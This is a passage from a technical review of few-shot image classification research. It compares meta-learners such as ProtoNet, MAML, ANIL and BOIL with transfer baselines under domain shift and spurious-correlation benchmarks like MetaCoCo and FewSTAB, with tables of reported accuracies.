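The ranking of the first three methods changed between datasets. ProtoNet scored 3.6 points higher than the SVM version on shoes with 50 training tasks, but 1.5 points lower on *mini*ImageNet.

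Shoes and everyday objects differ in many ways, so Setlur and colleagues also tested within *mini*ImageNet. They made new episodes from about 700 unused ImageNet photographs of each base class, which gave test tasks from the training distribution. The four meta-learners ranked in the same order as on the shoes. Two methods based on ordinary supervised training, including Chen and colleagues' baseline, beat all the meta-learners on novel classes but not the best of them on base classes. Meta-learning's advantage on the tasks it had trained for therefore disappeared when only the classes changed. This agrees with the bird results, where ProtoNet beat the baseline only after training on birds.

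Some common training choices raise accuracy on novel classes but lower it on base classes. Training ProtoNet on more classes at a time than the test uses, as its inventors recommended, had this effect. Researchers who tune a method on the standard benchmark may therefore be making it better on novel classes but worse on base classes.

The rankings under shift are not very stable either. When Setlur and colleagues tested on shoe attributes absent from training, ProtoNet and the ridge version tied or led, and the SVM version came third, the reverse of its position on *mini*ImageNet.

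Even within one benchmark, the choice of test classes can change which of two similar models scores higher. Setlur and colleagues compared a ProtoNet and a ridge model whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 unused ImageNet classes. In 100 random selections of 20 classes, the weaker model scored higher 15% of the time. When they drew 160 classes from a pool of 552, a difference of that size never reversed. Published margins of error usually leave out this source of variation, because they describe the variation between episodes drawn from one fixed set of classes. The 14-point gap between the baseline and MAML on birds is far too wide to result from the choice of classes, but many published improvements on *mini*ImageNet are about one point.

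### Are the images too much alike?

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) argue in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* that the standard benchmark is too easy because its training and test images come from the same source. Someone who has only five pictures of a rare symbol is unlikely to have thousands of labelled pictures of similar ones.

One study tested MatchingNet, ProtoNet and RelationNet on eight datasets: five of characters and symbols, two of everyday photographs and one of medical images. Each model classified novel classes after training on other classes from the same dataset, on a different dataset, or on only the support images, with no pre-training. Compared with no pre-training, training in the same domain raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points, and training in another domain raised it by 23.75.

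The difference of 9.66 points comes mostly from the characters and symbols, where training in the same domain added between 37 and 46 points. On *mini*ImageNet, the benchmark that most of this argument concerns, it added 9.97 points, only 2.02 more than training in other domains. The difference on CIFAR-FS, the other set of photographs, was 2.98 points. These differences may be small partly because each set of photographs served as an "other domain" for the other, and the two have much in common.

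The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different shifts. Let *B* be a model's accuracy on new images of its base classes, *N* its accuracy on novel classes in the same domain, and *X* its accuracy on novel classes in a new domain. Then

$$B - X = (B - N) + (N - X)$$

Setlur and colleagues study the first difference on the right, which comes from new classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues study the second, which comes from new kinds of image and which the standard benchmark leaves out. Lynxes can be a new class for a network trained on dogs, but photos of both can still share fur, outdoor light and perspective. *N* therefore underestimates performance on familiar tasks and overestimates performance in a new domain. Both differences also include any difference in difficulty between the test sets. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the test classes fixed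 and changing the training data, as in the last column of the bird table.

Accuracy depended heavily on which other domain the models were trained in. In 20-way 5-shot tests on Omniglot, models trained on Omniglot averaged 61.7%, while those trained in other domains ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%. The best of these other domains beat Omniglot by almost 11 points, so training in the same domain is not always an advantage. With 20 classes per episode instead of five, training in other domains lowered accuracy on the two sets of photographs.

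Fine-tuning on the support images added an average of 7.69 accuracy points after training in another domain but only 1.37 after training in the same one, which reduced the difference between them. With a single labelled image per class, fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy after training in the same domain, possibly because the model overfitted those images.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also tested whether the outside data needs labels. Their simplest method treats every unlabelled image as its own class. Each episode takes *n* images, uses altered copies of each as the support set, and trains the model to match the originals to the copies. This is close to contrastive learning, arranged as few-shot episodes. After fine-tuning, this method gained 27.71 points over no pre-training, almost the same as the 27.97 points gained with labelled data. Grouping the images into 1,000 clusters and using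 the clusters as classes gained 24.98 points.

These figures include fine-tuning and the earlier 23.75 does not, so they don't show that removing labels improved accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the label-free method gained 19.78 points, about half a point less than the labelled method's 20.35. That 20.35 should match the earlier 23.75, and the difference probably comes from averaging over a different mix of datasets and settings.

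**Limits of the 2026 study.** The study used three architectures from 2016 to 2018 and shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels so that all eight datasets could share one network. It trained for only 4,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 to 60,000 in the main tests of the 2019 study by Chen and colleagues. In 5-way 1-shot tests on Omniglot after training in the same domain, the 2026 models averaged 62.3%, while the same architectures scored between 97% and 98% in the 2019 study. The 2019 study added rotated characters as extra classes, but a gap of 35 points still suggests that the 2026 networks were undertrained. Longer training could widen or narrow the 9.66-point difference.

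ProtoNet benefited most from training in another domain, which fits with it being the best meta-learner on birds seven years earlier. But the 2026 study did not include MAML or a transfer baseline, so it can't show whether meta-learners still lose more than ordinary supervised networks. The evidence that they lose more comes from the comparisons of 2019 to 2021, which used encoders much smaller than DINOv3.

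## Why do meta-learned classifiers lose accuracy in new domains?

A transfer baseline also loses accuracy when the test images change from everyday photographs to birds or satellite pictures, but meta-learners usually lose more. A full explanation of the meta-learners' results has to account for both the shared loss and this difference. Several published explanations account well for the shared loss but not for the difference.

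### Supervision collapse

In *CrossTransformers* (2020), Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman pointed out that ProtoNet-style classifiers reached about 50% accuracy on Meta-Dataset's held-out ImageNet validation classes, while an equivalent classifier trained on those classes reached about 84%. They proposed that a network trained on class labels learns which training class an image belongs to and discards everything else, including features that would separate new classes. They called this supervision collapse. For example, ImageNet puts all commercial aeroplanes in one class, so a network can classify them correctly without learning how one airliner differs from another.

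To look for the problem, they took images from novel classes and found their nearest neighbours in ProtoNet's feature space, among images of both training and test classes. Only 5% of the neighbours came from the same class as the query. Many came from a single wrong training class, even when the images in that class looked quite different from each other. For example, one picture of a screw had neighbours showing buckeyes (the nuts of a tree), some with a single nut and others with a pile. One would expect this if training had packed each base class into a tight cluster, so that a chance pattern in a new image could put it in the wrong cluster. But a few mismatches don't show that the lost information would have prevented the errors, so the two remedies are a better test.

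Doersch and colleagues made half of the training episodes self-supervised by ignoring the labels and treating every support image as its own class. The network had to match differently altered copies of the same image. With cosine distance, ProtoNet's loss on such an episode is identical to SimCLR's.

In a ProtoNet with a ResNet-34 encoder, these episodes raised accuracy on Omniglot's handwritten characters from 49.9% to 68.5%, but the average gain on the other nine Meta-Dataset sources was only 1.0 point. Altering the images in ordinary labelled episodes lowered accuracy on nine of the ten sources, so the gain came from the matching task and not from the altered images alone. The gain also depended on how the network normalised its features. When it used averages saved from training instead of averages from the support set, the same episodes lowered accuracy on birds by 10.8 points.

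**Spatial matching.** ProtoNet averages an image's features over the whole picture, whereas the CrossTransformers classifier keeps them on a 14-by-14 grid. For each location *p* in the query, it searches the support images of class *c* for similar locations and builds a prototype from what it finds there:

$$t_p^c = \sum_{j,m} \tilde a_{jmp}\, v_{jm}, \qquad \tilde a_{jmp} = \frac{\exp(k_{jm}\cdot q_p/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i,n}\exp(k_{in}\cdot q_p/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

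Here *j* and *i* index support images, and *m* and *n* index locations in them. The vectors *q* and *k*, of length *d<sub>k</sub>*, are used to search for matching locations, and *v* holds the features to compare. The distance from the query to the class is the average of ‖*t<sub>p</sub><sup>c</sup>* − *w<sub>p</sub>*‖² over locations *p*, where *w<sub>p</sub>* is the query's feature vector at *p*. The classifier can therefore compare the wings in two pictures even if they are in different places.

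The next table shows percentage accuracy after training on ImageNet alone. The transfer baseline, from Tian and colleagues, fits a logistic regression on the features of an ordinary supervised network.

| Test images | ProtoNet | CrossTransformers | CrossTransformers with SimCLR episodes | Transfer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, novel classes | 51.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Aircraft | 51.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 63.1 |
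| Birds | 71.7 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| Omniglot | 57.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 64.9 |
| Traffic signs | 47.5 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| MSCOCO | 44.4 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| Average of all ten sources | 57.7 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Spatial matching added 13.8 points on average, and the self-supervised episodes added another 1.3. The 28-point gain on aircraft fits the theory, since ImageNet's labels don't record the differences between aircraft. But without the self-supervised episodes, CrossTransformers still learns only from class labels, so most of the improvement came from changing how the classifier compares images rather than what it learns from.

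The last column shows a bigger problem with supervision collapse as an explanation for meta-learning's loss of accuracy. The transfer baseline also learned from ImageNet's labels, so its features should have collapsed too, yet it averaged ten points higher than ProtoNet. Training in episodes may not account for the whole gap, because the training recipes also differed in other ways. Still, supervision collapse would explain why any label-trained network does poorly on new classes and domains, but not why ProtoNet does worse than the transfer baseline.

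### Feature reuse

Another explanation is that most of a meta-learned network hardly changes when it adapts at test time. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) found this in MAML, which trains a network to adapt quickly. On 5-way 5-shot *mini*ImageNet episodes, MAML scored 63.1% when the whole network could adapt and 61.0% with the encoder frozen, so that only the head could adapt. The encoder's features before and after adaptation had a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the head's outputs had a similarity below 0.5.

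This led to ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), a version of MAML that adapts only the head during both training and testing. It scored 61.5% on the same episodes and trained 1.7 times as fast as MAML. MAML therefore seemed to succeed by learning reusable features rather than by learning how to change them.

The only image datasets that Raghu and colleagues tested were Omniglot and *mini*ImageNet, with novel classes from the training domain. Reused features may serve well there and badly on another kind of image. If that is why MAML loses accuracy, a method that has to change its features should lose less. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, built such a method. Write the inner update separately for encoder and head:

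$$\theta_{\text{enc}}' = \theta_{\text{enc}} - \alpha_{\text{enc}}\nabla\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_{\text{head}}' = \theta_{\text{head}} - \alpha_{\text{head}}\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

MAML uses the same inner-loop step size for the encoder (α<sub>enc</sub>) and the head (α<sub>head</sub>). ANIL sets α<sub>enc</sub> to zero, and BOIL ("body only update in inner loop") sets α<sub>head</sub> to zero. With its head fixed, BOIL can learn a new task only by moving each class's features towards the head's weights for that class.

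The table shows the percentage accuracy of four-layer networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Arrows point from training images to test images, and all test classes are novel.

| Method | Part adapted | *mini*ImageNet → same | *mini*ImageNet → birds | Birds → birds | *mini*ImageNet → cars | Cars → cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Both | 61.8 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
| ANIL | Head | 63.0 | 55.8 | 70.9 | 46.6 | 62.0 |
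| BOIL | Encoder | 66.5 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 50.6 | 75.2 |

After training on *mini*ImageNet, BOIL was more accurate than MAML by 7.8 points on birds and 6.1 on cars. Oh and colleagues conclude that changing the features is crucial for new domains. But BOIL also led when the domain stayed the same, by 4.7 points on *mini*ImageNet and about 22 on cars. Training on *mini*ImageNet instead of cars lowered BOIL's accuracy on cars by 24.5 points and MAML's by only 8.7.

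Some of BOIL's lead also came from badly fitted heads in the other two methods. Oh and colleagues removed the heads and assigned each query to the class whose average support features were most similar to its own. On cars, MAML then scored 47.7% before adaptation and 47.5% after it, so MAML barely changed its features even in a new domain. Both scores were about three points higher than with MAML's adapted head. ANIL rose to 49.6%, one point below BOIL. All three methods took only one gradient step, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better. But they report that BOIL still scored highest when each method had its own best settings.

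The evidence is clearer with a larger encoder, ResNet-12. After training on *mini*ImageNet, BOIL was 2.0 points more accurate than MAML on *mini*ImageNet and 6.2 points more accurate on cars. After training on cars, its lead was 5.5 points on cars and 11.5 on *mini*ImageNet, where MAML scored 34.4%. Changing the features seems to help most when the training data is narrow.

Arnold and Sha (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning* by making the test classes as unlike the training classes as they could. They represented each class by its average features, then split each dataset's classes into training and test groups that lay far apart. MAML beat ANIL on all four datasets where they ran both, by 5.4 to 8.5 points, the reverse of the order on birds and cars. However, a simple fine-tuning baseline that adapts its encoder beat MAML on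 three of those four datasets, by more than 15 points on CIFAR-100, so the benefit of adapting the encoder didn't depend on meta-learning. The training and test classes came from the same dataset each time, so the test images differed less from the training images than satellite images would.

In *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*, Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025) improved adaptation by replacing MAML's plain gradient steps with steps whose geometry the network also learns. Their four-layer network scored 72.1% on *mini*ImageNet, 64.7% on birds and 54.2% on cars, all well above BOIL. But its accuracy still fell by 7.4 points from *mini*ImageNet to birds and 17.9 points to cars, close to MAML's drops of 8.7 and 17.2. Better adaptation raised accuracy on all three datasets without making the classifier much less sensitive to the change of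 domain.

Feature reuse also doesn't explain why every meta-learner lost more accuracy than the plain transfer baseline in the 2019 bird test by Chen and colleagues. The baseline froze its encoder and fitted only a new head, so it reused its features completely. So either MAML's features were less suitable for birds, or it made poorer use of the support images.

### Too much practice on one kind of task

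Unlike supervision collapse and feature reuse, overfitting to the training tasks is peculiar to meta-learning. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, derive it from the training objectives. Ordinary training lowers the loss of the weights as they stand, while MAML lowers only the loss after adaptation:

$$\text{ordinary: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad \text{MAML: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

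Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 1.0 before adaptation and 0.5 after it, and another has 2.0 and 0.4. Ordinary training favours the first set, but MAML favours the second because its loss after adaptation is lower. MAML's choice is right as long as new tasks resemble the training tasks. If adaptation works less well in a new domain, the network has to rely on its poor starting features.

Huisman and colleagues compared ordinary pre-training with MAML and Reptile, a related method that moves the starting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones. They found that the pre-trained features were more diverse and separated classes better. This fits their account but doesn't establish that the lack of diversity caused the loss of accuracy.

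The bird results also fit this account. ProtoNet beat the plain baseline after training on birds but lost to it after training on everyday objects. If ProtoNet had simply learned worse features, it should have lost both times.

*The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) found no significant benefit from training on more diverse tasks, even on traffic signs and MSCOCO, which supplied no training classes. The study tested six meta-learners with eight ways of choosing training tasks. Some of these repeated the same tasks throughout training, and others picked the most dissimilar classes. On a scale where random choice scores 1, task diversity ranged from 0 to 12.9. Repeating one batch of tasks worked about as well as drawing new ones.

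That last result is less surprising given that the experiment varied how the program combined classes into tasks much more than it varied the images. For ProtoNet on *mini*ImageNet, a batch held 32 tasks of five classes each. Drawn at random, these tasks would include about 59 of the 64 base classes, so the network still learned from nearly all of them.

*Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports a different result for the move from *mini*ImageNet to birds, where random and high-diversity choices of training tasks usually beat low-diversity ones. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) suggests how both results could be right, though it studies time series rather than images. It found that similarity between training and test tasks mattered more than diversity alone. Choosing more diverse tasks lowered accuracy on one test set and raised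 it on another, depending on whether it brought the training tasks closer to the test tasks. The earlier Meta-Dataset results fit this pattern, since extra training sources helped ProtoMAML mainly in the domains they came from.

### Smaller encoders, smaller images or less data?

Another explanation is that meta-learners did badly because researchers gave them weaker networks and less training, not because of meta-learning itself. This is largely right for novel classes in the training domain. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared MAML with a transfer baseline using the same architecture and optimiser, and trained both until they stopped improving. On *mini*ImageNet, MAML scored 62.4% and the baseline 60.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

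How well MAML's features compare with ordinary supervised features depends on the head that researchers use to test them. Raghu and colleagues found an advantage for MAML with a four-layer network. When they classified images by similarity alone, without a fitted head, MAML's features gave 61.5% accuracy and supervised features gave 54.4%. But Miranda's group fitted the same kind of logistic-regression head on both sets of features and got 59.7% for MAML and 60.1% for supervised training.

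A larger comparison followed in Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, which covers 21 benchmarks. It measures each difference as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of baseline} - \text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{\text{pooled standard deviation across tasks}}$$

One study measured how varied a benchmark is by the average distance between pairs of its tasks. The baseline led MAML by an average effect size of 0.09 on the less varied benchmarks, and MAML led by 0.105 on the more varied ones. Both effects are small by convention because they are below 0.2. These averages exclude comparisons classed as showing no difference, and they hide large differences in opposite directions. The baseline led by as much as 1.33 on textures, and MAML led by as much as 1.04 on birds.

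Matching the networks removes MAML's average deficit on novel classes, but Miranda, Yu and colleagues explicitly excluded cross-domain tests from their study. In cross-domain tests, MAML still trailed the plain baseline in the 2019 bird test and ProtoNet trailed BiT on Meta-Dataset, even though both models in each comparison had the same encoder size, image size and training images.

Larger encoders and images helped some meta-learners more than others. When Doersch and colleagues moved ProtoNet from a ResNet-18 with images 126 pixels wide to a ResNet-34 with images 224 pixels wide, its average accuracy on Meta-Dataset rose by only 1.6 points, and it became slightly less accurate on characters and traffic signs. Simple CNAPs gained much more from larger images, but almost entirely on photographs. Extra data explains why the transfer models trained on 300 million images outperformed the meta-learners,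 but not why those trained only on ImageNet did too.

Some of the remaining accuracy loss comes from adapting too little at test time, since taking more gradient steps or fitting a new head improved several meta-learners in new domains. Neither change requires repeating the original training.

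## Which few-shot classifiers suffer most from spurious correlations?

A few-shot classifier that recognises a lynx by the snow around it may misclassify an ordinary photograph of a lynx in a zoo.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, argued that pre-training makes few-shot classifiers rely more on spurious correlations. In their example, the novel classes are dogs and lions, and most dogs in the support set stand on yellow grass. The encoder was never trained to distinguish dogs from lions, but it represents grass and its colour very well, so the classifier mistakes lions on yellow grass for dogs. On this view, a better encoder could do more harm because it would represent the grass even more reliably.

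In one comparison, a large network, WRN-28-10, beat the smaller ResNet-10 on average but did worse on queries unlike the support images. However, likeness was measured from the pre-trained network's own predictions, so a query can count as unlike the support images because of its background or because the animal is lying down or half hidden. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

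Yue and colleagues described the problem with a causal graph. The pre-trained knowledge *D* influences an image's features *X*. It also influences the predicted label *Y*, through a summary *C* of the image in terms of what the encoder already knows. *D* is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can link grass to "dog" although grass doesn't make anything a dog. The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, splits the confounder into parts *d* and averages over them:

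$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_d P\big(Y \mid X=x,\, D=d,\, C=g(x,d)\big)\,P(D=d)$$

Here *do* means setting *X* from outside instead of observing it, and *g* computes the summary. In the simplest version of IFSL, each part is a block of features. ResNet-10 produces 512 features, so each of the eight blocks has 64. The method classifies the image from one block at a time and averages the eight predictions, which limits the influence of any block that mainly records grass.

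IFSL raised the accuracy of every method Yue and colleagues tried. With ResNet-10 on 5-way 5-shot *mini*ImageNet episodes, MAML rose from 70.9% to 76.4% and a linear head from 76.4% to 78.0%. But averaging several classifiers, as IFSL does, often raises accuracy anyway. Yue and colleagues also measured how much of the image region behind a prediction lay on the object. This share rose by only 0.6 to 1.5 points for the linear head and MAML, so most of the accuracy gain may be unrelated to backgrounds.

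They also conjectured that meta-learning may already protect a classifier against spurious cues, because training in random episodes mixes up the contexts in which classes appear. They pointed out that IFSL helped most meta-learners less than it helped fine-tuned classifiers. The average gains hardly differ, though, at 2.3 and 2.4 points, because MAML, a meta-learner, gained more than any other method. If the conjecture is right, meta-learners should lose less accuracy than transfer baselines when a spurious cue no longer predicts the class.

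### Cropping the background away

A more direct test is to remove the background. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) cropped *mini*ImageNet pictures by hand so that each contained little but the object. They cropped 2,700 pictures from 27 base classes and 800 from the 20 novel classes. They trained ProtoNet and a transfer baseline with a cosine-similarity head on whole pictures, cropped pictures, or an even mixture of the two. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in per cent.

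| Method | Training pictures | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on cropped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer baseline | Whole | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| | Cropped | 60.9 | 68.7 |
| | Mixed | 62.9 | 69.0 |
| ProtoNet | Whole | 52.7 | 56.8 |
| | Cropped | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| | Mixed | 59.2 | 65.0 |

After training on whole pictures, both methods gained 4.0 points when the test pictures were cropped to remove their backgrounds. Luo and colleagues conclude that backgrounds harm few-shot classification, whereas earlier research had found that they help when the test classes are the same as the training classes. However, cropping also enlarges the object, which makes it easier to recognise in a picture only 84 pixels wide, whatever the background.

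The gains were equal, so they are no evidence that ProtoNet is better protected than the baseline. ProtoNet seems to have been more vulnerable during training, since mixing in cropped images raised its accuracy on whole images by 6.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. But ProtoNet was also badly overfitting this tiny training set, so the cropped images may have helped only by adding variety.

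With the full *mini*ImageNet training set, Luo and colleagues compared the baseline with Exemplar, a version of MoCo that uses labels only to avoid treating images of the same class as negatives. On cropped pictures, Exemplar scored 85.1% and the baseline 82.9%. On whole pictures, Exemplar scored 78.1% and the baseline 80.2%. They took this as evidence that contrastive learning is good at identifying objects. But Exemplar lost 7.0 points when the pictures included the surroundings, while the baseline lost 2.6, so good object features didn't make Exemplar less sensitive to the surroundings.

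The proposed remedy, COSOC, looks for the object automatically. It takes many random crops from the images of a class and keeps those that resemble crops from most of the other images, on the assumption that dogs recur in dog pictures more often than any one background does. It trains partly on these crops and searches for shared content again in the test episodes. COSOC reached 85.2% accuracy on whole pictures. The ordinary baseline reached 82.7% when it too averaged over several crops, and cropping the test images by hand gave 87.4%.

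### MetaCoCo: photographs sorted by context

These experiments didn't control which contexts went with which classes. Zhang and colleagues built MetaCoCo for that purpose in 2024. They chose 100 common classes and 155 contexts, which are nouns and adjectives that often accompany the class names, and typed combinations such as "dog on grass" into image search engines. Starting from about a million downloads, they kept only images on which two annotators agreed, which took around 2,500 hours. The result was 175,637 images. (The text of the paper twice gives 17.6 thousand, which doesn't match its own tables.)

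MetaCoCo uses the 64 classes with the most images for training, the next 20 for testing and the last 16 for tuning. Search engines return more pictures of some things than of others, so splitting by image count also partly separates types of object. The training classes are largely animals and vehicles, while the test classes include sinks, sweaters, forks and curtains, with only two animals, the rat and the shrimp. A model tested on MetaCoCo therefore faces a large change in the type of object as well as any change in context.

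Many of the "contexts" are not backgrounds. For forks, every context is a colour or a material, and 274 of the 497 forks have the context "silver". Colour is spurious in the sense that a fork can be any colour, but a classifier that confuses silver forks with silver keyboards isn't relying on the background.

The contexts of the base classes don't single out a class very strongly either. MetaCoCo shows each class in many contexts rather than tying it to one. Grass is the context for 11% of the dogs, 12% of the cats and 17% of the bears, so it hardly separates these classes, whereas 90% of the dogs in the earlier example were on grass.

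**The CLIP index.** To show that MetaCoCo contains more spurious correlation than other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, which places pictures and text in one feature space. They computed the cosine similarity between each image and the name of its class, and between the image and the name of its context:

$$M_{\text{class}} = \cos(z_{\text{image}}, z_{\text{class name}}), \qquad M_{\text{context}} = \cos(z_{\text{image}}, z_{\text{context name}})$$

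MetaCoCo's images had the lowest average similarity to their class names, 0.142, compared with 0.211 for *mini*ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues infer that context weakens the link between image and class. MetaCoCo's images were also slightly more similar to their contexts than to their classes.

The index doesn't measure the correlation between class and context, though. It would give the same value whether every dog stood on grass or dogs stood on grass no more often than cats did. Low similarity can also have other causes. QuickDraw's doodles, which have no backgrounds, scored 0.168, and Stanford Cars' photographs scored 0.164. Both scores are closer to MetaCoCo's than to *mini*ImageNet's.

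The context labels also allow a better test, which needs no comparison with other datasets. A classifier that relies on context should do better when the support and query images share contexts than when they don't, and Zhang and colleagues report that the methods they tested did. They published this result only as a chart, so there are no exact figures for each method's loss. Their description of the episodes also doesn't require the classes to have different contexts, so all five classes could appear on grass, in which case the grass wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart.

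### Which methods did worst on MetaCoCo?

The main results are accuracies on MetaCoCo alone. The table gives a selection, in per cent, for 5-way episodes.

| Method | Approach | Encoder | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | Meta-learning | ResNet-12 | 36.6 | 50.5 |
| MAML | Meta-learning | ResNet-12 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| BOIL | Meta-learning | ResNet-12 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| ProtoNet | Meta-learning | ResNet-12 | 42.7 | 59.5 |
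| R2D2 | Meta-learning | ResNet-12 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| Baseline | Transfer | ResNet-12 | 46.8 | 60.8 |
| LP-FT-FB | Transfer | ResNet-12 | 56.2 | 70.2 |
| MoCo | Self-supervised | ResNet-50 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| SimCLR | Self-supervised | ResNet-50 | 58.1 | 71.2 |
| PUTM | Transductive | ResNet-18 | 60.2 | 72.4 |

R2D2 fits a ridge regression to the support features in each episode, and LP-FT-FB is a more elaborate fine-tuning method. PUTM is transductive, meaning it processes all the queries in an episode together. Unlike the other methods in the table, it can therefore learn from unlabelled images in the queries' own contexts.

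ANIL, which adapts only its head, scored lowest, and the plain transfer baseline beat all five meta-learners with the same encoder. If training in episodes protected a classifier against spurious cues, we would expect the opposite. But the baseline's margin over R2D2 and ProtoNet was about one point with five support images, and with a small four-layer encoder the three were within a point of each other. Another meta-learner, Versa, had an unsound run with the small encoder and one support image. It scored exactly 20.0% with a margin of error of zero, so it had probably learned to give every query the same answer.

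Zhang and colleagues also noticed that a deeper encoder sometimes did worse, as expected from the argument about pre-training. ProtoNet's 5-shot accuracy was 59.5% with ResNet-12 and 57.8% with ResNet-18. However, their ResNet-12 has more channels in its later blocks and uses an extra technique to reduce overfitting, so it isn't clearly the weaker network.

**Comparison with *mini*ImageNet.** Low accuracy on one benchmark does not by itself show that a method has degraded. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with published ones on older benchmarks and found that every method did worse on MetaCoCo. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) tested eight of the same methods on ordinary *mini*ImageNet episodes, so its figures allow an approximate version of that comparison. Both studies used a ResNet-12 encoder and images 84 pixels wide. The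 figures are 5-shot accuracies, with differences computed before rounding.

| Method | *mini*ImageNet | MetaCoCo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFS | 78.7 | 56.7 | 22.0 |
| BOIL | 72.8 | 55.6 | 17.2 |
| ANIL | 67.7 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| DN4 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 15.2 |
| ProtoNet | 74.5 | 59.5 | 15.0 |
| CAN | 76.7 | 62.4 | 14.4 |
| R2D2 | 74.4 | 60.1 | 14.2 |
| Baseline++ | 71.1 | 58.5 | 12.6 |

RFS, the logistic-regression baseline of Tian and colleagues, had the largest difference, and Baseline++ had the smallest. Both are transfer baselines, so the comparison is not evidence that either transfer learning or meta-learning is generally more fragile.

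The comparison also doesn't show that spurious correlations cause the difference. The models in each column were trained on that benchmark's base classes and tested on its novel ones. MetaCoCo's web pictures may be harder to classify, and telling sweaters from T-shirts after training mostly on animals and vehicles is a different problem from the one in *mini*ImageNet. The comparison shows that good results on *mini*ImageNet don't carry over to MetaCoCo, which may be reason enough to test on both.

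### FewSTAB: planting a cue in the support set

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, FewSTAB, avoids comparing different datasets by drawing its episodes from an existing test set. It selects images so that each class appears with a particular cue in the support set, but that cue is misleading in the queries. The model and the novel classes stay the same, so the difference from randomly drawn episodes is a real drop in accuracy.

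To identify what each test picture contains, Zheng and colleagues used an image-captioning model to describe it and kept the nouns and adjectives as attributes. This gave 1,111 attributes for *mini*ImageNet. They count an attribute as spurious for a class if some images of the class have it and others don't.

1. Draw five classes at random, and pick a different spurious attribute for each. Suppose that vases get "blue" and bowls get "green".
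2. For each class, choose support images that have the class's own attribute and none of the other four. The vases are then all blue and the bowls all green.
3. For the queries, look for images that lack the class's own attribute but have the attribute of another class. A green vase qualifies, since a classifier that learned colours will call it a bowl.
4. Among these images, prefer those with few other common attributes, so that the classifier can't get the right answer from a cue that nobody planned.

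For the last step, let *p<sub>a</sub>* be the share of a class's candidate queries that have some unplanned attribute *a*. Each image *x* gets the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{a \in x} p_a$$

where the sum runs over the unplanned attributes in the image, and the images with the lowest scores become queries. If too few images carry another class's attribute, the program settles for images that merely lack their own.

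The measure is worst-class accuracy. In each episode *t*, Zheng and colleagues took the accuracy *M<sub>c</sub>*(*t*) on the class where the model did worst, and averaged over *T* = 3,000 episodes:

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{c} M_c(t)$$

Worst-class accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy even without a planted cue. With 15 queries in each of five classes, random guessing would average 20% overall but only about 9% on the worst class.

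### How much did each method lose?

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods. Of those not yet described, LEO adapts a compressed code and generates weights from it, DN4 compares small regions of images, and CAN and RENet use attention to relate a query to the support images. The table gives worst-class accuracy for 5-way 5-shot episodes from *mini*ImageNet. The middle column is for a control in which they selected queries in the usual FewSTAB way but drew support images at random, so that no cue was deliberately planted. The last column shows how much further accuracy fell when they planted the cue, as a share of the accuracy in the middle column.

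| Method | Random episodes | Selected queries, random support | Selected queries, planted cue | Total drop | Share lost to planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 25.4 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 25% |
| BOIL | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 6% |
| LEO | 41.3 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 15.0 | 23% |
| ProtoNet | 52.0 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 19.9 | 26% |
| DN4 | 42.7 | 36.7 | 27.6 | 15.1 | 25% |
| R2D2 | 50.8 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 15.5 | 20% |
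| CAN | 54.2 | 46.7 | 36.4 | 17.8 | 22% |
| RENet | 56.5 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 20.3 | 24% |
| Baseline++ | 44.9 | 37.7 | 29.5 | 15.4 | 22% |
| RFS | 55.7 | 48.2 | 36.9 | 18.8 | 24% |

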